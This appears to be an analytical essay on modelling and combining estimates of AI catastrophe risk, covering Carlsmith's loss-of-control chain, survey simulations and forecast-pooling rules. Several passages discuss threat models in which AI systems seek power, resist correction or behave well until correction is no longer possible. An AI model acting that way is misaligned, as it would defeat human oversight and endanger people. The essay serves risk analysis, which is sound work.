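Each step that happens is evidence that the systems are hard to control, so the probability should rise to 68% for the second step, 76% for the third and 79% for the fourth. An analyst who leaves all six steps at 50% gets an estimate too low by a factor of eight. This error comes from leaving the shared cause out of the model, though one could also call it a mistake in the inputs.

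The number of steps can also affect the estimate more than it should. Carlsmith notes that people may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps can lower the result. Six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%, and twelve multiply to 28%. He doesn't reject splitting arguments into steps, because a single overall guess can obscure how many things have to happen.

A single chain also underestimates the risk when several routes lead to the same outcome. Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound for this reason, since it leaves out cases where somebody builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or where a less advanced system seeks power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His figure also excludes catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power, such as those in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

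If three independent routes each have a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. Shared causes lower this total, whereas they raise the estimate when every event must happen. If the three routes always open or close together, the total is 5%. An analyst therefore can't tell whether assuming independence is cautious or reckless without knowing whether catastrophe requires every event or only one.

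The AI safety researcher Nate Soares proposed reversing Carlsmith's structure. In Carlsmith's chain, safety is the default, because catastrophe requires every step to happen. Soares took catastrophe as the default and argued that several things must all go right to prevent it. Suppose a cautious respondent tends to answer 80% whatever the question. Six such answers give a 26% chance of catastrophe in a chain like Carlsmith's and a 74% chance in one like Soares's. The answers refer to different events in the two chains, but the resulting estimates conflict, so at least one set of answers must be wrong. A respondent who saw only one chain might never notice.

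### Drawing the steps from a survey

In 2022, a health economist replaced Carlsmith's numbers with answers from a survey. The 42 respondents came from online communities that discuss AI risk, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. The economist kept most of Carlsmith's steps but assumed that advanced AI would be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause deliberately with AI they control.

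A calculation that ignored the spread of the answers gave a risk of 18.7%. The economist then ran 5,000 simulations, using a method from research on why nobody has detected alien civilisations (the Fermi paradox). In each simulation, the computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, so the result usually combined several people's views. It then multiplied these answers to get the risk in that simulated world.

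About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% of them had a risk of 50% or more. The headline figure of about 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, an average that very low values pull down sharply. The simple mean was about 9.6%, so much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from the choice of average.

The typical world has a lower risk than the mean because a high answer cannot make up for a very low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer cannot raise that product, even at 100%. Much of the mean comes from the few worlds where every answer is high. If the computer draws 80% or 20% with equal probability, separately for each of six steps, the mean is 1.6%, but about two-thirds of the worlds have a risk of 0.4% or less. The 1 world in 64 with 80% at every step supplies a quarter of the mean.

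The economist's conclusion that we probably live in a low-risk world fairly describes the typical simulated world on these inputs, but it doesn't make the overall probability of catastrophe low. If the simulated worlds represent what the analyst doesn't know, the overall probability is the simple mean of the probabilities in those worlds. Planning for the typical world would ignore the 5% of worlds in which catastrophe is at least as likely as not.

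The spread is still useful for deciding what to study. Among the loss-of-control steps, answers about whether dangerous behaviour would grow until humanity lost power best separated low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. The economist therefore recommended more research on whether people could contain a system that behaved dangerously.

### What the critics disputed

Critics objected to the fixed chain, in which every step must happen. Some respondents probably answered close to 50% to avoid sounding overconfident, or did not fully account for the earlier steps, and both habits lower the result of such a chain. The critics expected the same survey method to give a much higher but equally misleading figure if the model had several alternative routes.

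They also objected to mixing answers from different people. Suppose one respondent gives 10% for all six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each respondent's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If the computer instead picks one of their answers at random for each step, the mean is only 2.6%. Mixing makes sense if each respondent is independently right about some steps and wrong about others, but much less sense if they disagree about something basic that affects every step, as in the example of systems that are either hard or easy to control.

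The economist accepted that this was the strongest objection, but replied that the correlations in the survey were modest and mostly involved the question of how hard it is to make AI safe. Merging steps that people might see as the same left the headline figure largely unchanged, although it made very low-risk worlds less common. As a further check, the economist multiplied each respondent's own answers instead of mixing answers from different respondents. This raised the geometric mean of the odds from 1.6% to 2.3% and the simple mean from about 9.6% to 17.3%.

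Missing answers account for some of that difference, and the economist considered it tolerable given that the inputs were uncertain by a factor of ten or more. That judgment is reasonable for the headline figure but less reassuring for the simple mean, which nearly doubled even though the answers came from the same survey. SaferAI's simulation avoids this problem because each run uses one expert's estimates throughout.

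The objection to the fixed chain remained unresolved. The economist agreed that it needed a separate analysis, but wasn't sure that more routes would raise this particular risk, because some of them might lead to deliberate misuse instead of loss of control.

### Adding the order of events

In a later essay, the economist changed one structural assumption, about timing. Carlsmith's chain has an overall deadline but no dates for the steps, so it cannot show whether researchers find a way to make AI safe before a catastrophe happens. The new model has three possible outcomes: an AI catastrophe through loss of control, a solution that removes that danger, and an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war. Each simulation draws dates from the survey and records which outcome comes first.

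The economist fixed the probability of each step at its survey average, so that any change would come from the timing. The risk of catastrophe through loss of control fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution in 2060, so in a model that used only the medians, the solution would always arrive too late. But about 20% of the responses put the solution first, so in some of the simulated worlds it arrives in time.

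Part of the fall in the estimate is not reassuring, because it comes from simulated worlds where another disaster happens before AI would have caused a catastrophe. The economist also assumed that a solution would arrive all at once and reduce the danger to zero, which tends to lower the estimate. Changing the assumed date of AI's invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the estimated risk.

Other structural changes would raise the estimate. Both of the economist's models, like Carlsmith's chain, in effect give AI one chance to cause a catastrophe. If developers released ten systems and each had an independent 5% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40%. A reduction of a third is small compared with the range of 1% to 40% that Carlsmith got by varying his inputs. Changing the structure can matter less than changing the inputs, and an analyst can't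 tell which matters more without trying both.

### What each model family can represent

All of these variations keep part of Carlsmith's chain. Model families differ from each other more than these variations do, because some families cannot represent events that are central to others.

Attack-chain models such as SaferAI's are good at showing where AI helps an attacker and which step a defender could block. They handle common causes less well. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models assume independent parameters with little justification. But an AI system that is good at writing malicious code, for example, is probably also good at helping that code avoid detection. Modelling every such link takes a lot of work, since a model with five parameters has 10 pairs and one with ten has 45.

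Attack chains are also mostly static. A real attack can last for weeks while the attacker and defender respond to each other, and both sides change their methods from month to month. A single representative chain may not cover even one year of these changes.

Bayesian networks handle common causes better. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which the probability of each variable's possible states depends on the states of its "parents", the variables with arrows leading into it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these networks to judge when AI-enabled cyber risk becomes intolerable. One variable in the paper's illustration is the increase in phishing caused by AI, which could depend on the availability of AI tools and on how well defenders detect phishing.

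The earlier example forms a very small network. Its parent variable is whether AI systems are hard to control, and arrows lead from it to all six steps. The network gives the correct 13.1% without anyone adjusting the later steps by hand. If the first step happens, the probability that the systems are hard to control rises from 50% to 80%, and the probability of each remaining step rises to 68%. The analyst can also work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes.

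A more detailed model requires more probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no parents needs a separate probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of its parents' values. Analysts often simplify by allowing only success or failure at each step, which leaves out partial successes. The choice of states can also hide differences among the most severe outcomes. If the worst state is "intolerable", the output doesn't distinguish a loss just over the limit from one a thousand times larger.

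Feedback is also hard to represent, because the arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop. More attacks may lead to better defences, which then reduce attacks. An analyst can represent this by repeating the network for each month, so that attacks in one month affect defences in the next, but every link between months needs more estimates. Alternatively, the analyst can keep the network simple and revise it often. Jackson and colleagues stress in the threshold paper that such revisions must cover the structure as well as the numbers. Experts at the workshop behind the open-problems paper doubted that the field had enough resources to keep up.

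Models that extrapolate from incidents don't need a list of causes. If one software flaw let attackers into hundreds of firms, the losses are in the record whether or not anyone modelled the flaw. The record also reflects past feedback, such as firms improving their defences after an attack. But these models don't separate these effects, so they cannot show what would happen if AI changed one of them. Incident records often omit which AI tools the attackers used, or whether they used any. Jackson and colleagues expect comparisons with attacks made without AI to become harder as AI becomes routine in such operations.

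Loss-of-control arguments can cover events with no precedent, including conflict with a system that tries to avoid correction. Carlsmith discusses at length how feedback from early failures could lead to product recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on some systems, and he thinks these responses might well be enough to prevent a catastrophe. But they could fail if AI improves too quickly, if safer systems are less competitive, or if dangerous systems behave well until correction is no longer possible.

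His calculation, however, reduces all of this to a few numbers. He gives the trillion-dollar step a 35% chance of not happening partly because he expects warnings before a major failure. A reader who thinks governments would respond more slowly can raise that step's probability above 65%, but can't tell from the model how far to raise it or whether the same slow response should also raise the probability of the next step.

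| Model family | Main strength | Common causes | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack chains | Shows where AI helps a known kind of attack | Mostly missing between steps | Mostly missing |
| Bayesian networks | Links many causes and updates them with evidence | Explicit, if the analyst includes them | Needs a network repeated over time |
| Incident extrapolation | Uses recorded sizes and frequencies of harm | Past effects only, not separated | Past effects only, not separated |
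| Loss-of-control arguments | Covers events with no precedent | Inside the analyst's judgement of each step | Inside the analyst's judgement of each step |

### Changing one assumption at a time

A developer can test how much its estimate depends on structure by keeping the inputs fixed, changing one structural assumption at a time, and reporting the range of results. For example, the loss-of-control estimate of 10% a year could come from multiplying a 40% chance that a system pursues goals its operators did not intend, a 50% chance that safeguards miss this, and a 50% chance that the system can then do catastrophic damage.

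| Structural assumption | Yearly probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One system, with independent steps | 10% |
| A shared cause makes the last two steps both 80% likely or both 20% likely, with equal probability | 13.6% |
| Two independent systems, each with the original three steps | 19% |
| Engineers have an even chance of correcting the fault before it does damage | 5% |

The estimate ranges from 5% to 19% across the different model structures. By comparison, raising the first input in the original chain from 40% to 50% moves the estimate only to 12.5%. Most structural changes require at least one new number, such as the 50% chance that a correction comes in time, and the developer should publish those numbers with the range.

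Nobody has said how likely each structure is, so the range is not a confidence interval. Changing one assumption at a time also misses combinations. For example, two independent systems that each have the shared cause would bring the figure to 25%, outside the reported range. The developer should also check whether the ranking of possible safeguards changes from one structure to another. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different estimates of damage even when the same measure would help most in both. In that case, the developer could choose a safeguard without settling which structure is right, but would still not know whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

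The same test changes the attack-chain estimate of 0.01% much more. Adding loss of control as a separate route, with its 10% probability, raises the estimate to just over 10%. The test can reveal a gap of that size only if the analyst thinks of the missing route and is willing to give it a probability.

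## Rules for combining risk models and what each does to the tail

The developer in the running example has three estimates of its yearly risk of catastrophe: 0.01% from attack chains, 0.1% from past incidents and 10% from a loss-of-control model. Testing each model's structure is unlikely to make these estimates agree, so a developer that wants a single figure has to combine them. Forecasters call a set of models of the same quantity an ensemble and have many rules for combining its estimates. Common rules give results from 0.1% to 3.4% here, depending mainly on how much the highest estimate affects the result.

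### Combining three probabilities

The simplest rule is the linear pool, a weighted arithmetic average. If model $i$ gives an event the probability $p_i$ and has the weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1, then

$$P_{\text{linear}} = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

The three estimates average 3.4% with equal weights. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, interpret the members of a linear pool as alternative predictions, each with probability $w_i$ of being the true one. Murray and colleagues' mixture of experts is in effect an equal-weight linear pool.

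The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds instead:

$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{log}}}{1-P_{\text{log}}} = \sum_i w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

With equal weights, this is the geometric mean of the odds, the same average that produced the health economist's headline figure of 1.6%. It gives the developer 0.22%, because low estimates pull it down sharply. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), forecasts of 0.1% and 50% combine to about 3%, whereas their arithmetic mean is 25%.

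*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a reason to average log odds, which measure the strength of evidence. If several forecasters start with the same belief and each then receives different evidence, the logarithmic pool is what a person would believe after receiving evidence of average strength. This justification is weak for the three model families. The attack-chain figure is low because the model has no row for loss of control, and logarithmic pooling treats that missing row as strong evidence that loss of control won't happen, when it isn't evidence of that at all.

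The third rule is to take the median:

$$P_{\text{median}} = \text{median}(p_1, \dots, p_n)$$

Here it is 0.1%. Taking the median makes sense if an extreme estimate is more likely to be a mistake than a correct warning.

The rules react very differently when one model changes its estimate.

| Rule | Original estimates | Loss-of-control estimate rises to 50% | Attack-chain estimate falls to zero |
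|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 3.4% | 17% | 3.4% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.22% | 0.46% | 0 |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The linear pool keeps the severe model's contribution. With three equal weights, the result is always at least a third of the highest estimate, however low the others are. But the average hides where the risk comes from. The loss-of-control model supplies 99% of the 3.4% average, and none of the three models gives an estimate close to that average. Three models that agreed on 3.4% would produce the same average, but their agreement would mean something different, so a developer that publishes the average should publish the three inputs with it.

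The median keeps one wildly wrong model from distorting the developer's estimate, but it also limits the influence of one model that is right about a danger the others leave out. It would stay at 0.1% even if the loss-of-control estimate rose to 99%.

If any model gives an outcome zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too, because the rule, as *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) writes it, is a weighted product of probabilities. A very small estimate can have nearly the same effect. If the attack-chain estimate fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a trillion, the linear pool would hardly move, but the logarithmic pool would drop from 0.22% to about 1 in 200,000. Risk models can easily produce such small numbers by accident, for example by leaving out a route to harm or by multiplying probabilities as if the steps were independent when they are not.

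### Combining whole loss distributions

An exceedance curve needs a rule for combining distributions, not just single probabilities. Let $F_i(x)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives to a loss of $x$ or less. The linear pool averages these probabilities at each loss:

$$F_{\text{linear}}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, F_i(x)$$

Quantile averaging works in the other direction. It takes the loss that each model gives for a certain percentile $\theta$ and averages the losses:

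$$F_{\text{quantile}}^{-1}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, F_i^{-1}(\theta)$$

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, explain the different assumptions behind the linear pool and quantile averaging. The linear pool retains disagreement between models as real uncertainty about the world. Quantile averaging, which forecasters also call Vincentization, assumes that each model is an imperfect estimate of one true distribution, so high and low predictions are errors that should cancel out.

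Suppose an incident has just happened and two models predict its cost. Both give a bell curve for the base-10 logarithm of the loss in dollars, with a standard deviation of 1. The mild model's curve is centred on 6, or $1 million, and the severe model's on 12, or $1 trillion. The two models have equal weight.

A loss of more than $100 billion has a probability of 84% in the severe model and practically zero in the mild one, so the linear pool gives 42%. Quantile averaging produces a bell curve centred on 9, or $1 billion, with the same standard deviation of 1. On that curve, $100 billion is two standard deviations above the centre, so the chance of exceeding it is 2.3%.

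The combined distributions have the same mean on the logarithmic scale but very different spreads. The variance of a linear pool is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{linear}} = \sum_i w_i\,\sigma_i^2 + \sum_i w_i\,(\mu_i - \mu)^2$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of model $i$ and $\mu$ is the overall mean. The left-hand sum is the models' own uncertainty, which is 1 here, and the right-hand sum is their disagreement, which is 9. Quantile averaging removes the 9.

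Quantile averaging also moves most of the probability to a range where neither model puts much. Each model gives a 2.3% chance of a loss between $100 million and $10 billion, and so does the linear pool, but quantile averaging gives 68%. If the models differ because one assumes that an attack stays inside a single company and the other that it spreads to the whole banking system, a loss in that range may be the least likely outcome.

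Quantile averages also depend on the scale. If the analyst averages dollars at each percentile instead of logarithms of dollars, the trillion-dollar model dominates every average, and the chance of a loss above $100 billion rises from 2.3% to 76%. The linear pool gives 42% on either scale. An analyst who reports a quantile average of losses therefore has to report the scale too.

Howerton and colleagues tested quantile averaging and the linear pool on simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. In one test, the models disagreed about structure, with two assuming that immunity lasts and two assuming that it wanes. Outbreaks tended to end with either 500 to 1,000 cases or 1,500 to 2,000. Quantile averaging put the upper peak of its combined distribution between 1,000 and 1,500, where few outbreaks ended, and the linear pool scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes.

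The results differed for the size of the epidemic's peak, which comes before immunity has time to wane. On peak size, the models disagreed mainly about one number, the transmission rate, and quantile averaging scored better on 54% of outcomes. When the true rate was the average of the models' rates, quantile averaging scored better on 71%.

The three AI model families differ on which events can happen at all, so their disagreement looks much more like the one about immunity. That favours the linear pool. However, the simulation was an easy test for both rules, because the true epidemic always lay within the range of assumptions that the models covered. Howerton and colleagues also warn that a linear pool overstates the chance of extreme events when the models differ only through noise, and that quantile averaging understates it when their differences are real.

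### New evidence and added-up risks

Statisticians also judge the rules by whether they give consistent answers. One test is external Bayesianity, which a rule passes if updating each model on new evidence and then combining them gives the same result as combining them first and then updating.

For example, the developer might find a warning sign that is ten times as likely in a year with a catastrophe as in a year without one. If that ratio holds in all three models, each model's odds rise tenfold, and their estimates become 0.1%, 1% and 53%. The linear pool of these new estimates is 18%, but if the developer instead updates the original pooled figure of 3.4%, the result is 26%. The logarithmic pool gives 2.2% whether the developer pools or updates first.

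The linear pool fails here because the weights stayed fixed. The warning sign is also evidence for the loss-of-control model, which assigned a higher probability to a catastrophe, and hence to such a sign, than the others did. If the developer uses Bayes' theorem to revise the weights along with the estimates, the result is 26% whether the pooling comes before or after the update. External Bayesianity is therefore a good argument for the logarithmic pool only if the weights must stay fixed.

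The other test is whether a rule adds up risks consistently. If two events cannot both happen, the probability of one or the other is the sum of their probabilities. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that a linear pool gives the same total whether the analyst adds before or after combining, but a logarithmic pool may not. The difference is large in the loss example. If the analyst combines the two complete loss distributions logarithmically, the chance of a loss above $100 billion is 2.3%, the same as with quantile averaging of the logarithms. If the analyst takes only that one probability from each model and combines the two logarithmically, the result is 0.12%.

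No formula can pass both tests. Some statisticians argue that neither failure matters much, because a combined distribution is not any one person's belief and need not behave like one. For a risk estimate, though, failing to add up seems worse, because analysts build such estimates by adding up separate routes to harm. With a logarithmic pool, the total would depend on how they had divided the routes.

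### Rules that learn from past outcomes

All the calculations so far used equal weights. Bayesian model averaging and stacking instead set the weights using past outcomes. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) describes Bayesian model averaging as standard practice among forecasters, but calls the equal-weight linear pool hard to beat.

Bayesian model averaging is a linear pool in which each weight is the probability that the model is true, given the data $D$:

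$$P(y \mid D) = \sum_k P(M_k \mid D)\, P(y \mid M_k, D), \qquad P(M_k \mid D) \propto P(D \mid M_k)\, P(M_k)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome to predict and $P(M_k)$ is the weight of model $k$ before seeing the data. The method assumes that one of the models is true. A model gains weight if it assigned a high probability to what happened.

Stacking doesn't assume that any of the models is true. It looks for the mixture that would have predicted past outcomes best. With a logarithmic score, the weights are

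$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w} \sum_t \log \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y_t)$$

where $p_k(y_t)$ is the probability that model $k$ gave to the outcome at time $t$, and the weights are not negative and add up to 1. *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions* (2020) describes stacking as fitting such a mixture of the models' forecasts.

Neither method works well for the developer, because the record contains no catastrophes. Starting from equal weights, Bayesian model averaging would lower the estimate from 3.4% to 3.1% after one quiet year. The data barely distinguish the models, so the result still depends mostly on the starting weights.

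Stacking works badly when the record contains no catastrophes, because the mixture with the best score is then the one that gave catastrophe the lowest probability. All the weight goes to the attack-chain model, and the estimate falls to 0.01%, whether the record covers one year or ten. A sensible analyst would not apply stacking to such a record, but any method that rewards past accuracy tends to do something similar with it.

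Forecasters also use past outcomes to correct the linear pool's width. A forecast is calibrated if events to which it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Combining calibrated forecasts in a linear pool generally gives a distribution that is too wide, because it adds the models' disagreement to uncertainty that they had already allowed for. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) sets out a correction called the beta-transformed linear pool:

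$$G(x) = B_{\alpha,\beta}\left(\sum_i w_i\, F_i(x)\right)$$

$B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative beta distribution, and the analyst fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to past data. If both are 1, the linear pool is unchanged. Equal values above 1 make it narrower.

Such a correction can change the tail enormously even if it changes the middle only moderately. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, the outcomes that were at the 33rd and 67th percentiles move to about the 25th and 75th. A 1% chance of exceeding some large loss becomes 0.03%, and a 0.01% chance becomes 0.000003%, or about 1 in 33 million. An analyst who fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to ordinary losses would have no evidence for cutting the probability of extreme losses by that much.

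### The record in weather and epidemic forecasting

Weather forecasters can use these methods because they soon learn what the weather was. For example, *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) fits the beta-transformed pool by choosing the parameter values that give the best average score over a training period. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier weather research in which Bayesian model averaging gave calibrated probabilities and narrower intervals than the raw set of forecasts.

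Weather forecasters don't all use the same rule. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* (2020) uses quantile averaging, partly because the spread between models was unstable. The individual forecasts were already calibrated, so there was less reason to widen the combined forecast to reflect disagreement between them. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) points out that quantile averaging can produce a combined forecast that is too narrow when the individual forecasts are too narrow. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, cites a study in which quantile averaging beat both the linear and logarithmic pools when the individual forecasts had large biases in their central values.

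Epidemic forecasting offers a more direct comparison of the rules. Several research teams submit forecasts to a shared hub, which combines them. Shandross and colleagues tested four equal-weight combinations on forecasts from FluSight, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's flu forecasting challenge. The 42 models, from 25 teams, forecast weekly hospital admissions in 54 places up to four weeks ahead, over two seasons from 2021 to 2023.

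The main measure was the weighted interval score, which penalises wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. Lower scores are better. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside an interval, so a 95% interval should have 95% coverage.

| Forecast | Weighted interval score | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 31.866 | 40.3% | 85.0% |
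| Linear pool, normal tails | 34.393 | 57.4% | 96.0% |
| Linear pool, log-normal tails | 34.394 | 57.4% | 96.0% |
| Median of quantiles | 37.672 | 47.8% | 81.1% |
| Mean of quantiles | 39.480 | 46.1% | 77.9% |
| Simple baseline | 47.095 | 49.9% | 77.6% |

The linear pools had the best scores of the four combinations, and their 95% intervals contained close to 95% of outcomes. The quantile rules' 95% intervals missed about four times as many outcomes as they should have. Much of the linear pools' advantage came from the 2022–23 season, which had an unusually timed and very large peak. The quantile rules did better in the milder season before it. A wide forecast helps in a season with a surprise but scores worse otherwise, and two seasons are too few to show how often surprises occur.

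The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub also favoured a form of linear pool for longer projections, which covered three months to a year ahead. It published 14 rounds from February 2021 to November 2022, each with four to nine teams and up to four scenarios, such as high or low vaccine uptake. From the fourth round on, it mainly used a trimmed linear pool, which drops the highest and lowest probabilities at each point before averaging the rest.

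*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared this rule with the individual models on cases, hospital admissions and deaths in each round. The rule ranked first in 19 of the 42 comparisons and in the top three in 39. Its 95% intervals contained only 78% to 80% of outcomes, but those of a typical single model contained 40% to 42%. It also beat an ordinary linear pool and a median of quantiles.

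The trimmed pool would drop two of the developer's three estimates, 0.01% and 10%, and leave 0.1%. The rule with the best record in this hub would therefore discard the loss-of-control model completely. Trimming also improved the linear pool for 69% of outcomes in epidemics simulated by Howerton, Runge and their co-authors when one model had an extreme transmission rate. But the researchers had deliberately set that rate outside the range of the simulated truth. The test therefore shows that trimming helps when the outlying model is wrong, but it did not cover cases where that model alone is right.

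### Ordinary scores and extreme outcomes

Teams submitted 23 percentiles of each flu forecast, from the 1st to the 99th. The linear pool needs a complete curve, so Shandross and colleagues had to choose a shape for the part beyond those percentiles. They tried a normal tail and a log-normal tail, and the scores differed by 0.001.

The choice therefore hardly matters for ordinary planning, but it matters a great deal for extreme outcomes. For example, if a log-normal curve and a normal curve both have a median of 100 admissions and a 99th percentile of 300, the chance of more than 1,000 admissions is about 1 in 2 million under the log-normal curve and less than 1 in a trillion trillion under the normal curve. An analyst cannot tell which curve is closer to the truth from a score based on percentiles up to the 99th.

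A better score would not fully solve the problem. Proper scoring rules give forecasters the best expected score when they report their true beliefs. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that any such rule can miss arbitrarily large differences in the tail, even when the forecaster reports the whole distribution.

Replacing 0.1% of a thin-tailed forecast's probability with a fat-tailed distribution changes the expected score very little, and in 100 observations from the resulting mixture, there is about a 90% chance that none comes from the fat-tailed part. But far enough into the tail, nearly all the remaining probability comes from that part. Brehmer and Strokorb show that a mixture's extreme value index, the standard measure of tail thickness, equals that of its fattest-tailed member, however small that member's weight.

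A linear pool is a mixture of the models' distributions, so its tail is as fat as that of the most extreme model in it. This is an advantage if the extreme model is right, but good scores on ordinary outcomes can't show whether it is. According to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), testing forecasts of rare events can take very large samples even with a suitable score.

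Many of the individual COVID-19 models were badly overconfident, and combining them in a way that preserved their disagreement helped. AI risk models have had far less testing, so it is reasonable to expect that they are overconfident too. That is a reason to prefer a wider combined distribution, but it doesn't support any particular probability for outcomes beyond those the hubs observed.

The COVID-19 scores also leave out some of the worst surprises. The evaluation excluded 79 of 400 projection weeks because a variant the scenarios hadn't allowed for had become dominant. Such variants disrupted 7 of the 14 published rounds, after 22 weeks on average. Excluding those weeks was fair for comparing the models, since a projection can't be tested once its assumptions fail, but it means the scores only show how well the combined forecasts did while the world stayed roughly within the scenarios.

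### The workshop's proposal to average several models

The 22 experts at the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling largely agreed that the field should expect to need several models. Jackson and colleagues give two reasons. Different questions may need different models, since a model built to test whether a system has crossed a risk limit may be poor at comparing safeguards. Comparing and averaging models with different assumptions may also be the most defensible way to deal with deep uncertainty. They cite Bayesian model averaging in climate science and epidemiology as a precedent.

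The case for using several models is strong, but the precedent from weather forecasting doesn't apply here. Bayesian model averaging weights models by how well they predicted past outcomes, and the same paper acknowledges that even near misses are poorly documented for AI catastrophes. Without a record of outcomes, the method is a linear pool weighted by judgement. The developer could still use it, but could not claim the calibration that weather forecasters achieve with it.

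The proposal also leaves the combination rule open, and Jackson and colleagues list methods for combining models among their research priorities. In the running example, the "average" of the same models is 3.4% under the linear pool and 0.22% under the logarithmic pool. If the developer's limit were 1% a year, it would exceed the limit under the linear pool and meet it under the logarithmic pool. The developer should fix the rule before seeing the results, because otherwise it would be tempted to choose whichever rule kept it within the limit.

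Reporting only an average also hides the disagreement between models, which Jackson and colleagues value as a sign of which assumptions matter most. They add that agreement should increase confidence, but it should do so only to the extent that the models don't share the same inputs and blind spots.

Some disagreement between models comes from differences in definition. For *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (2023), Shea, Borchering and colleagues asked 16 groups in spring 2020 to project what would happen if a US county of 100,000 people reopened its workplaces during the pandemic. In the first round, the groups gave very different answers for the number of days that workplaces would be closed, even under a plan that never reopened them, because they were counting from different dates. After a discussion, they all gave the same number. AI risk modellers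 could have similar trouble with "catastrophe" or "loss of control", and averaging their estimates before they had agreed on definitions would mix real disagreement with differences in definition.

The groups' 17 models also support the workshop's suggestion that different models can rank the same measure first. The models mostly ranked the four reopening plans in the same order, although their projections of infections and deaths varied greatly. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* reports a similar pattern for Ebola.

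Shea and colleagues combined the models in an equal-weight linear pool, which gave information that the rankings lacked. The median number of patients at the height of the outbreak was similar whether workplaces stayed closed or reopened two weeks after the peak. But the chance of needing more than the county's 200 hospital beds was 11% under closure and 34% under reopening, a threefold difference that the medians don't show.

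AI risk models may produce the same ranking of safeguards less often than the epidemic models did. The epidemic models all described infection passing between people, so closing workplaces reduced harm in each of them, but the AI model families describe different dangers. Suppose stricter identity checks on customers halve only the attack-chain estimate, and closer monitoring of the AI system's actions halves only the loss-of-control estimate. Identity checks would then rank higher in the attack-chain model and monitoring in the loss-of-control model, and the combined figure would depend on the combining rule.

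| Rule | No new safeguard | Identity checks | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 3.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.22% | 0.18% | 0.17% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Under the linear pool, monitoring is clearly better. Under the logarithmic pool, the two safeguards are almost equally good, because halving a tiny probability counts for about as much as halving a large one. Under the median, neither has any effect. The linear pool gives the most sensible answer if the loss-of-control model has a real chance of being right, but that answer depends almost entirely on the one-third weight the developer gave that model.

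## Weights on model families, and errors shared across years and developers

The developer's loss-of-control model has a weight of one-third only because there are three model families. If the other two share the remaining weight equally, a 5% weight on loss of control gives a yearly estimate of 0.55%, and a 50% weight gives 5%. Without a record of catastrophes, the developer can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth. But it may not need a precise weight. If its limit is 1% a year, the estimate exceeds that limit at any weight above about 9.5%, so the developer can ask its experts whether the loss-of-control model should have a weight of more than about 1 in 10.

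Earthquake engineers have used weights like these for decades. A nuclear plant may have to survive shaking so strong that it occurs once in 10,000 years on average, and no site has instrument records nearly that long. Engineers therefore weight rival models by judgement, usually in a logic tree.

### Logic trees in earthquake hazard analysis

A logic tree branches wherever experts disagree about an input. One set of branches might be rival models of how often earthquakes happen near the site, and the next might be rival equations for how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance. The weights at each fork add up to 1, and the weight of a complete path is the product of the weights along it. In *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva give a small example for two Italian cities, in which five models of earthquake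 rates and three of ground shaking make 15 paths. If a rate model has a weight of 30% and a shaking model has a weight of 50%, the path through both has a weight of 15%.

Each path produces its own exceedance curve, for shaking instead of harm. The mean hazard curve is the weighted average of these curves, which makes it a linear pool. The analyst can also draw percentile curves, such as the 84th. At each level of shaking, paths with at least 84% of the total weight give a probability at or below that curve.

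The weights usually come from experts. Annaka, Satake and colleagues sent a questionnaire to tsunami and earthquake specialists and used the answers to weight rival hypotheses in a tsunami logic tree for Japan (*Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis based on logic-tree approach*). US guidelines from 1997 set out four levels of procedure, from a small team working alone to many teams of experts who discuss the evidence together.

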